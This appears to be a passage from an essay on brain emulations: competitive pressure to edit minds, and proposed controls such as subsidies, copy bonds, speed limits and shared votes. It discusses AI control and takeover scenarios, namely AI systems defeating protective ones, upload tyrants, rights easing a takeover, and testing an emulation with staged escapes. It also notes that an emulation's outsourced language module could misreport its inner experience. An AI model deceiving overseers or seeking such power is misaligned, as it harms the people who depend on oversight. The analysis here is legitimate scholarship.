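Hanson also assumed that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human abilities when emulations arrived. AI experts had told him informally that their fields had come 5–10% of the way to human level in twenty years, and at that rate the rest would take centuries. Alexander objected that formal surveys of researchers gave much earlier dates, and that engineers usually build a working machine before they understand the biology. For example, they made cars without copying muscles and power stations without copying the chemistry of cells. Progress in the decade since then has supported Alexander's view. Learned AI systems already do software tasks that take a skilled person more than a day, while nobody has emulated a worm's brain.

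Emulations would therefore probably join an economy already reshaped by learned AI systems. This weakens Hanson's argument about human legacy, as he foresaw. He wrote that if ordinary software took over most jobs first, people might invest so much in other designs that copying anything from brains would no longer be worthwhile.

Emulations might be too expensive to employ. The LessWrong essay on emulation and the AI transition put the cost of a realistic emulation running at human speed at roughly $40,000 an hour. If an AI agent could do the same hour of work for $40, the emulation would cost a thousand times as much. Cheaper chips would not close the gap, because they would make AI agents cheaper too. In a post on software engineering among emulations, Hanson expected emulation hardware to get cheaper about as fast as other computer hardware, which would keep the relative cost of emulations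 steady. To make emulations competitive, engineers would have to make them more efficient by simplifying their neurons or replacing some of them, which would make the emulations less like brains.

Emulations might also survive by borrowing from learned AI. They could begin by using AI systems as tools, as people do, and then connect to them more closely. Each improvement in AI would raise both f and k in the formula, since software could take over more of the work and do it more cheaply. Teams of a grandmaster and a program outperformed chess programs alone for about ten years, and the partnership between an emulation and its software might be just as temporary.

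AI could also borrow from brains. Bostrom warns in *Superintelligence* that research on emulation might instead produce neuromorphic AI, which imitates some features of the brain without reproducing any particular one. Such a system might use some of the brain's efficient methods without having any person's memories. Bostrom also expects that if emulations came first, they would eventually develop AI more powerful than themselves, which he calls a second transition. Hanson agrees that human-level AI software would come after emulations in his scenario, but only after the economy had doubled many times.

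Finally, emulations might keep jobs that require being human. Some people would pay for a friend who remembers a childhood, or for songs by someone who has had a broken heart. Manufacturers might want to know how a product feels to a person. Emulations could also help monitor less humanlike AI systems, as Salamon suggests, and their employers would have a strong reason to forbid editing because they would be relying on the emulations' knowledge of how people behave. These jobs could support unmodified emulations indefinitely, but only as many as customers were willing to pay for, and few customers would care whether a worker was human if most of them were companies run by software.

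A rich emulation would not need a job. It could keep its whole mind and pay for its hardware out of investment income, much as Bostrom's hobbyists grow their own vegetables and knit their own cardigans. Humanlike thinking would then survive among emulations that could live on their investments, even after it had disappeared among those that had to work.

### What the conclusion depends on

The argument that competition would wear away humanlike thinking needs four premises, and different kinds of evidence bear on each.

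| Premise | Would support it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Savings on computing decide who gets copied | Wages close to running costs, in jobs where computing is most of the expense | Prices that depend mainly on land, materials or legal costs |
| Cheap software can replace large parts of a brain | Emulated animals that behave and learn normally for years with trained networks in place of brain regions | Replacements that fail in new situations, or cost more to connect than they save |
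| The replaced parts do not earn their keep | Modified copies that do better than unmodified ones over a whole career | Modified copies that win short tests and later fall behind |
| The change removes something people value | A well-supported theory on which the resulting mind feels less or nothing | A well-supported theory on which its experience survives |

Few customers pay for thinking alone, so cheaper computing would lower most prices by less than the full saving. If computing made up a tenth of a product's price, cutting its cost to 40.6% of its former level would lower the price by only about 6%. A company might give up that advantage to keep a worker whom customers liked. In jobs that consist entirely of computing, such as writing software or legal contracts, the same cut could lower the price by about 59%, so the pressure to change would be much stronger.

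Neuroscientists could test the second premise on emulated animals long before anyone emulated a person. Once they had an accurate emulation of a fly or a mouse, which does not exist yet, they could replace one brain region at a time and compare the animal with an untouched copy in situations new to both. If the replacements kept failing, outsourcing might be almost useless, a possibility Bostrom allows for, and humanlike minds would be safer from competition.

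Learned AI systems already write software without sleep, friendship or play, so paid work of that kind does not require a human mind. But they learned to do it from what people wrote, and future writing may not come from people with friends and hobbies. Short trials would not show whether a society of edited minds could keep producing new ideas for centuries.

No experiment can settle the last premise, and outsourcing would make it harder to investigate. Researchers usually find out what someone feels by asking. In Bostrom's story, emulations hire one company to put their thoughts into words and another to manage their goals. If researchers asked such an emulation whether it still enjoyed music, the language module would help compose the answer, and it could produce a convincing yes even if the emulation no longer did.

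## Could emulated minds be kept humanlike, and at what cost?

An emulation that outsourced its thinking could undercut one that kept its whole mind, so keeping emulations humanlike would require enforceable rules. Bostrom, Shulman and Dearnaley have proposed some. Hanson thinks strict control would do more harm than good. Any such rule would also restrict minds that, if functionalists are right, are people.

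### Changing what competition rewards

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom first considers preventing harmful kinds of mind from appearing. Copying errors would be easy to prevent, since engineers could check each copy against its source before starting it. Learning is harder to control, because an emulation can pick up a new idea or connect two modules that affect each other unpredictably. To prevent all of this, a government would have to ban experiments and keep society from changing, which Bostrom thinks undesirable in itself. It would also be too late, because some people alive today would, if they uploaded, make many copies and happily give up leisure to get ahead. Their copies would take over even if no new kind of mind appeared.

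Bostrom's other option is to change the fitness function, which determines how many copies each kind of mind leaves. Laws and institutions already influence who prospers, and Bostrom would use them to favour "eudaemonic" minds, meaning those that are conscious and still enjoy things like friendship and humour for their own sake. A ban on outsourcing would be simple, but society would lose all the benefits of outsourcing. He prefers to tax outsourcing and subsidise eudaemonic minds.

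The figures from the previous section show how this could work. Suppose that a whole mind costs $5 an hour to run, that one which has outsourced 60% of its computing costs $2.03, and that both do equally good work. For employers to be indifferent between them, the tax t and the subsidy s must together cover the gap of $2.97. If outsourcers make up a share m of the workforce and the tax pays for the subsidy, then

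t = 2.97 × (1 − m) and s = 2.97 × m

If 90% of workers are outsourcers, taxing them about 30 cents an hour pays for a subsidy of $2.67 an hour for the other workers. Either kind of worker then costs an employer $2.33 an hour.

Bostrom doubts that eudaemonic minds could survive on their own money without such help. Powerful outsourcers might rob them or persuade governments to pass unfair laws. Some eudaemonic minds would also change their values over time, and their numbers would shrink unless as many outsourcers changed in the other direction. Public goodwill would not be enough either, because even if a million people wanted such minds to exist in the distant future, each would see that their own contribution made almost no difference and would spend the money on something else.

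The tax puts any country that imposes it alone at a disadvantage. In the example, a rival country that allowed only outsourcers could run about 15% more workers for the same money. If the two populations started equal and the rival used its whole advantage to make extra copies, its population would be 99 times as large after 34 generations. That would take about 12 days if emulations run at 1,000 times human speed and a generation lasts one year of their own time. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton, which would have no rivals, could keep such a policy going. Countries that foresaw the result might drop their subsidies before they fell behind.

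A singleton could be a world state, but Bostrom's examples also include a stable alliance, a superintelligent machine and a shared moral code that people enforce on one another. A singleton could allow experiments because it could still step in if one went wrong. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), Bostrom and Shulman suggest that rivals could also rely on "treaty bots", AI systems that enforce an agreement. Two countries that distrusted each other could build one together, but this would fail if either could hide a flaw from the other.

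A singleton would risk permanent oppression, as Bostrom admits, and it would also have to decide which minds deserve the subsidy. A conscious mind that loved games no human could follow would count as eudaemonic, though it thought nothing like a person. Someone who wants human thought to last would need a narrower rule, such as a limit on how much of the brain model an emulation may replace. Inspectors could easily check whether an emulation met that limit, but they would learn little about how much of a person was left, as the cerebellum example showed.

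The singleton would have to control learned AI systems too. *Technology will destroy human nature* warns that AI systems with no duty to respect human life and property might defeat the ones that protect people.

### Limits on copying, speed and editing

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) suggest judging a rule about copying emulations by whether we would accept it for humans with the same powers. They imagine people who can have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. A few would have far more children than they could support, and any welfare system would soon go bankrupt. Governments would probably issue permits, or make parents post a bond large enough to meet each child's needs.

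Emulations pose a greater danger to welfare systems because they may be much cheaper to keep alive than humans. Shulman and Bostrom suppose that the energy one human needs for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year. If a government paid everyone the same basic income and allowed unlimited copying, the payment would fall towards what a digital mind needs, which would be too little for biological people to live on.

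The size of the bond would determine what kind of society emulations had. If hardware costs $5 an hour, and an hour counts as a full life for a spur, the bond is $5. If every copy is entitled to fifty years at that rate, the bond is about $2.2 million, and hardly anyone would make spurs. Employers would argue for the lower figure, and the spurs would probably agree, because employers would have picked originals who did not mind ending. Bostrom and Shulman similarly think consent cannot reliably protect digital minds, because one unusually compliant person could copy herself into an enormous exploited underclass whose members had all agreed to the terms.

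Nobody could enforce these rules without seeing inside computers. Bostrom and Shulman accept this, and say society must be able to govern any hardware that could house a digital mind, including private machines, because otherwise an owner could create, imprison or torture minds in secret. They compare such inspection to child protection services. To preserve privacy, the inspector could be a digital mind that forgets each visit after reporting on it, like Shulman's treaty inspectors. But better encryption might make some crimes easier to hide. The inspector would also have to give up its memories for its job, which people might want the rules to prevent.

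Limiting how fast emulations run would give everyone more time. In the earlier example, a rare type of emulation with a 10% copying advantage became the majority in 27 days, but at human speed it would take 73 years. Bostrom and Shulman add that if wars and revolutions came at their usual intervals, but measured in digital time, nobody could expect to survive them all. At one upheaval per century of emulated experience, an 80-year human life would include 800 upheavals.

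However, a speed limit would not change which minds competition favoured, and the reward for cheating would be huge. A firm that secretly ran its emulations at 1,000 times human speed for a month would get 83 years of work from each. A limit that applied only to emulations would also shift work to learned AI systems.

Rules on self-editing would protect humanlike thought most directly. Bostrom proposes "safety pacts", in which an emulation copies itself before an edit and gives the copy the power to undo the change within a set time. Bostrom and Shulman suggest letting saved earlier versions of an emulation approve or veto changes after seeing their effects. They worry most about edits that remove the wish to reverse them. For example, an emulation that could no longer feel lonely would not miss its friends, so it might not want the change undone.

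Under a pact that requires an earlier self's approval for edits, it is hard to choose which earlier self should decide. If it is always the version from just before the latest edit, a long series of small, approved changes could add up to any change at all. If it is always the first version, a two-hundred-year-old would need permission from the person she was at thirty. Such a pact also does little to protect an emulation that must accept an edit or lose its hardware, unless the law stops employers from making that demand.

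### One vote among all the copies

Dearnaley argues in *3. Uploading* that uploads would want what people want, so they would be as angry as anyone at being slaves or second-class citizens. People who expected that treatment would refuse to upload, or would campaign for uploads' rights while still alive. He concludes that society must either forbid uploading or give uploads rights as close to human ones as it can.

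Under his rule of one vote per original person, the copies would also share one set of human rights and one unit of moral worth, as would the original if the scan did no harm. Election officials would have to trace every copy back to its original. Shulman and Bostrom also suggest that people who copy themselves might have to share their voting power with the copies. Otherwise, whoever could afford the most copies would win elections.

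Having all copies of a person share one vote works well for recent copies, which would mostly vote alike. But a copy that has spent thirty years in its own job and marriage has its own political interests, and a thousandth of a vote gives it almost no say. If, as Hanson forecasts, most work went to copies of about 1,000 people, a trillion emulations would share about 1,000 votes. Eight billion biological people could outvote them by 8 million to one, even though emulations would do nearly all the work.

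Dividing moral worth is harder to defend than dividing votes. Torturing a million copies of Dave would surely do more harm than torturing one. Bostrom and Shulman hold that running a conscious program twice produces twice as much experience. They also propose that two beings with the same functioning and the same experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist, so each copy of Dave would count in full. But they allow that minds of equal status may need different laws, so they could still support limiting the votes of copies made illegally in bulk.

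A commenter told Dearnaley that societies have often denied power to most of their people. Dearnaley replied that modern technology makes sabotage more effective, so an advanced society cannot safely have many skilled, angry people. The commenter doubted that this would protect uploads, because the authorities could switch off troublemakers or copy them less often. The doubt is reasonable, since fear of sabotage would protect uploads only if they were able to commit it.

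### Dearnaley's case for AI police

Dearnaley's worry about uploads extends well beyond elections. An upload would combine ordinary human self-interest with the advantages of software, such as speed, backups, copies and perhaps the ability to merge copies that have only recently separated. Police and courts struggle even with criminals of ordinary ability. A psychopath with enhanced abilities would be like the evil genius of fiction, and a decent person with them might become an autocrat who controlled every detail of other people's lives.

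Uploads would also threaten one another. Dearnaley imagines that you raise your IQ to 1,000, then find that someone with Stalin's morals has reached 10,000. Such scores have no clear meaning, because IQ compares people with one another, but an upload could gain a similar lead in speed or number of copies. Whoever improved fastest could rule everyone else, and torture and thought control would work better in a virtual world than they ever have in ours. Dearnaley does not expect virtual palaces to satisfy tyrants. They also want admiration, security and obedience, and they seldom retire, because they have made too many enemies to give up power safely.

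Dearnaley thinks minds of very unequal ability could practically share a society only if a well-aligned superintelligent AI, at least twice as clever as the cleverest upload, ran the legal system and enforced the limits on enhancement. Uploads that wanted extra abilities might have to give up mental privacy, accept close supervision, or let engineers make them more caring. He thinks making every upload trustworthy instead would be technically harder than aligning an AI, and would require persuading all of them to agree. He therefore calls aligned AI "the only solution to the uploading problem", and thinks uploading without aligned AI is more likely to go badly than AI without uploading.

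This conclusion depends on how quickly a leader could pull away from everyone else. If brains are as hard to improve as Hanson thinks, many uploads might stay roughly equal and restrain one another, as people do now. Dearnaley also concedes that most people are not as badly misaligned as an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. A tyrant usually wants subjects, so even if uploading were more likely than AI to go wrong, its failures might be less likely to kill everyone. Tyranny would still be terrible, and a tyrant who could copy loyal guards and restore himself from backups might rule forever.

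The remedy also removes much of the reason for wanting emulations as successors. People who favour emulations because they do not trust engineers to align a learned AI would have to trust such an AI anyway. It would have the final say over the future, and emulations would be subject to its decisions.

One commenter suggested that if nobody can align an AI, engineers could upload a human, then monitor, control and edit the upload until it was trustworthy. They could read and change every part of the simulated brain, and neuroscientists already know more about brains than anyone knows about an unfamiliar artificial network. The commenter called this dystopian but would accept it if humanity's survival depended on it.

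### Hanson's case against control

In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, Hanson argues that fear of digital minds could lead people to enslave them, which would harm biological humans too. He starts with how human culture evolves. Individuals can test a new song or tool, and the good ones spread, but a new norm about marriage or status is hard to test alone because it works only if a person's associates share it. Such norms improve mainly when whole cultures compete and the worse ones die out. He believes this process has weakened because the world now has fewer distinct cultures, which face less pressure from war, hunger and disease and change faster from within. He calls the result cultural drift, and counts falling birth rates among its effects. He expects a shrinking population to nearly stop innovation in a little over half a century.

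Digital minds could replace the missing workers, but they would start with our culture and might drift as we do. Hanson therefore compares them with us on the three things cultural evolution needs.

| | Effect of digital minds, according to Hanson |
|---|---|
| Selection between cultures | Much stronger, because wages would fall to subsistence and badly adapted cultures could fail |
| Variety of cultures | Unclear: cheaper travel and communication would reduce it, but groups might handle the transition differently |
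| Drift within each culture | Probably about the same as ours, relative to their faster pace of change |

If biological people kept digital minds under tight control, the minds could not form cultures with their own norms, and Hanson thinks everyone's culture would keep drifting until the minds revolted. He would instead let them change their values about as much as human descendants would have in a world without digital minds, even if the change happened much faster. The argument also counts against Bostrom's singleton, a world with one authority, because no rival could replace that authority if its norms went wrong.

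Hanson's remedy depends on the assumption that whatever is adaptive is also worth having. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a post about his 2024 talk, questions this. Hanson said in the talk that the Amish and Mennonites double in number every twenty years and might dominate the world in a few centuries. The post observes that if cultures with few children die out and more fertile ones replace them, selection is working as it should. Hanson's fears of lost innovation and lost liberalism make sense only to people who already value those things, and they could simply say that they want their culture to last.

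People in an Amish future would think much more like us than heavily edited emulations would. The Amish have ordinary human brains, children, friendships and hymns. An Amish future would lose much of what Hanson wants to save, but a culture of digital minds could lose more even if it were perfectly adaptive.

Cultural competition alone might not make emulations think less like humans. Human brains have supported hunting bands, monasteries and stock exchanges, so emulations could adopt strange norms and still think like people. But cultural norms would also determine whether emulations could edit their own minds. If emulations ran at 1,000 times human speed, a norm against editing would have to survive a thousand years of their history in each ordinary year. The strong selection that Hanson wants would favour any culture that dropped the norm and became more productive.

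Hanson's comparison with slavery is strongest where biological people would own digital minds or forbid them to form communities, and weaker against laws that would bind everyone, such as a ban on robbery. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) takes a position between Hanson's and Dearnaley's. It makes a case for letting digital people own property, make contracts and perhaps sue humans, partly because minds that can get what they want lawfully have less reason to take it by force. But it warns that some rights could make a takeover easier by giving digital people more legitimate power. It also suggests minimum standards for the kinds of mind anyone may create.

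### What shaping an emulation would do to it

Bradley and Saad describe how a company might make an emulation safe. In their fictional example, a company called OpenMind combines many people's brain scans into one emulation, Emma. It tests her with staged escapes and false chances to copy herself or kill her enemies. When she chooses badly, engineers erase her memory, adjust her and test her again. They use fear and stress to stop her having unwanted thoughts, and make her dislike reflecting on her own values. This stage lasts about ten million years for Emma, but just under two years in the outside world.

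Bradley and Saad identify ten ways OpenMind may wrong Emma: creating her for its own purposes, destroying earlier versions of her, making her suffer, deceiving her, brainwashing her, watching her constantly, exploiting her work, confining her, stunting her abilities and denying her a political voice. They add that a mind so unlike ours might suffer harms we cannot imagine.

They wrote about aligning AI, but several of the same wrongs could come from rules meant to keep emulations humanlike.

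| Safeguard | Possible wrong | Closest rule for biological people |
|---|---|---|
| Bond or permit for each copy | Limits on reproduction, which is not on the list of ten | The duty to support one's children |
| Speed limit or ban on self-editing | Stunting | Drug laws |
| One vote shared among copies | Denying a political voice | None: identical twins have a vote each |
| Inspecting private computers | Surveillance | Search warrants and child protection |
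| Resetting a mind to an earlier state | Destroying a person or their memories | None |
| Training a mind to want what its makers want | Brainwashing | Upbringing and schooling, within limits |

Bradley and Saad argue that the company could not excuse its treatment of Emma by saying that her life is good on balance, even if it gives her plenty of pleasure. They compare this to a person who punches a colleague and tries to excuse it by having once supported her pay rise. Pleasure for later versions of Emma also does nothing for the versions that engineers deleted.

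The company might say instead that a less ethical rival would otherwise get there first. Bradley and Saad object that if every company reasons this way, together they create the race that each fears. This is a good reply to one company's excuse, but it leaves open what a government should do about a real tyrant. Bradley and Saad claim that anyone who harms an emulation for the sake of safety has a lot to justify, not that safety could never justify it.

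Engineers might also try to make Emma agree to her treatment. Bradley and Saad discuss Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft imagined by the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza. It flies happily into the Sun because its makers gave it that desire. Emma, by contrast, does not begin with the desire to serve. Engineers have to instil it, so she can't have agreed to the process that produces her agreement. She also can't give informed consent while the tests depend on deceiving her.

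An accurate emulation of one volunteer would avoid some of these problems. It would start out sane, without millions of years of correction, and the volunteer could discuss the terms before her scan. If she agreed to a speed limit, each of her copies would remember agreeing. But promising to let a company rewrite her mind whenever it liked would be much closer to selling herself into slavery, and many people would refuse to hold her copies to that promise.

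### Do emulations have a stronger claim to be left alone?

Shulman and Bostrom give two reasons why choosing a digital mind's desires may be less troubling than engineering a child's. Programmers have to give the mind some preferences, so they have no natural starting point to leave alone. They may also be able to build a mind without inner conflict, whereas an engineered child might have to suppress other wishes.

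Neither reason applies well to an emulation. Its natural starting point is the mind of the person scanned. If engineers made Ruth's emulation love tax law, it might still have her old longing to paint and feel torn between the two. Changing it would also damage relationships and plans that began before the scan.

A trained AI system has no such earlier life, at least until the later rounds of training. If Shulman and Bostrom are right that a mind's origin does not affect its moral status, a conscious AI system with settled values of its own could have much the same claim as Ruth's emulation.

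The emulation's claim is also clearer because we have better evidence that it can suffer. Bradley and Saad think it reasonable to give an emulation at least a 50% chance of being conscious and having moral interests. They argue that even a 1% chance that its interests matter as much as a human's would mean that treating it as OpenMind treats Emma needs a justification. An advanced AI system might also deserve consideration, but its mind could be so unfamiliar that its developers would not notice when they harmed it. An emulation's developers would understand much better what they were doing to it.

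Bradley and Saad tentatively suggest taxing the owners of systems that show signs of having moral interests. The tax would rise with the strength of those signs and with how badly the owner would be treating the system if it did have such interests. It would have the opposite effect to Bostrom's subsidy. Employers of ill-treated emulations would pay the most, and could avoid the tax by switching to software that showed no signs of feeling. That would spare some minds from suffering but leave fewer jobs for humanlike ones.

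### The choice between change and control

If nobody intervened, emulations could edit their own minds and outsource their thinking until they no longer thought as people do. Human descendants could change a great deal too, but we let them, and most of us will not live to see people a thousand years from now. Emulations could run much faster than human brains, so within a year we might meet some that had changed for a thousand years of their own time, and they could hold most of the world's wealth.

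A law could forbid emulations from making a million copies of themselves or thinking a thousand times faster than humans. This would leave them about as free as our children, who can't do either. But governments could enforce the law only by inspecting the machines that emulations run on, which could mean searching their thoughts. Parents can teach their children values, but the children are free to reject them when they grow up. If emulations had the same freedom, they might eventually vote to repeal the law.
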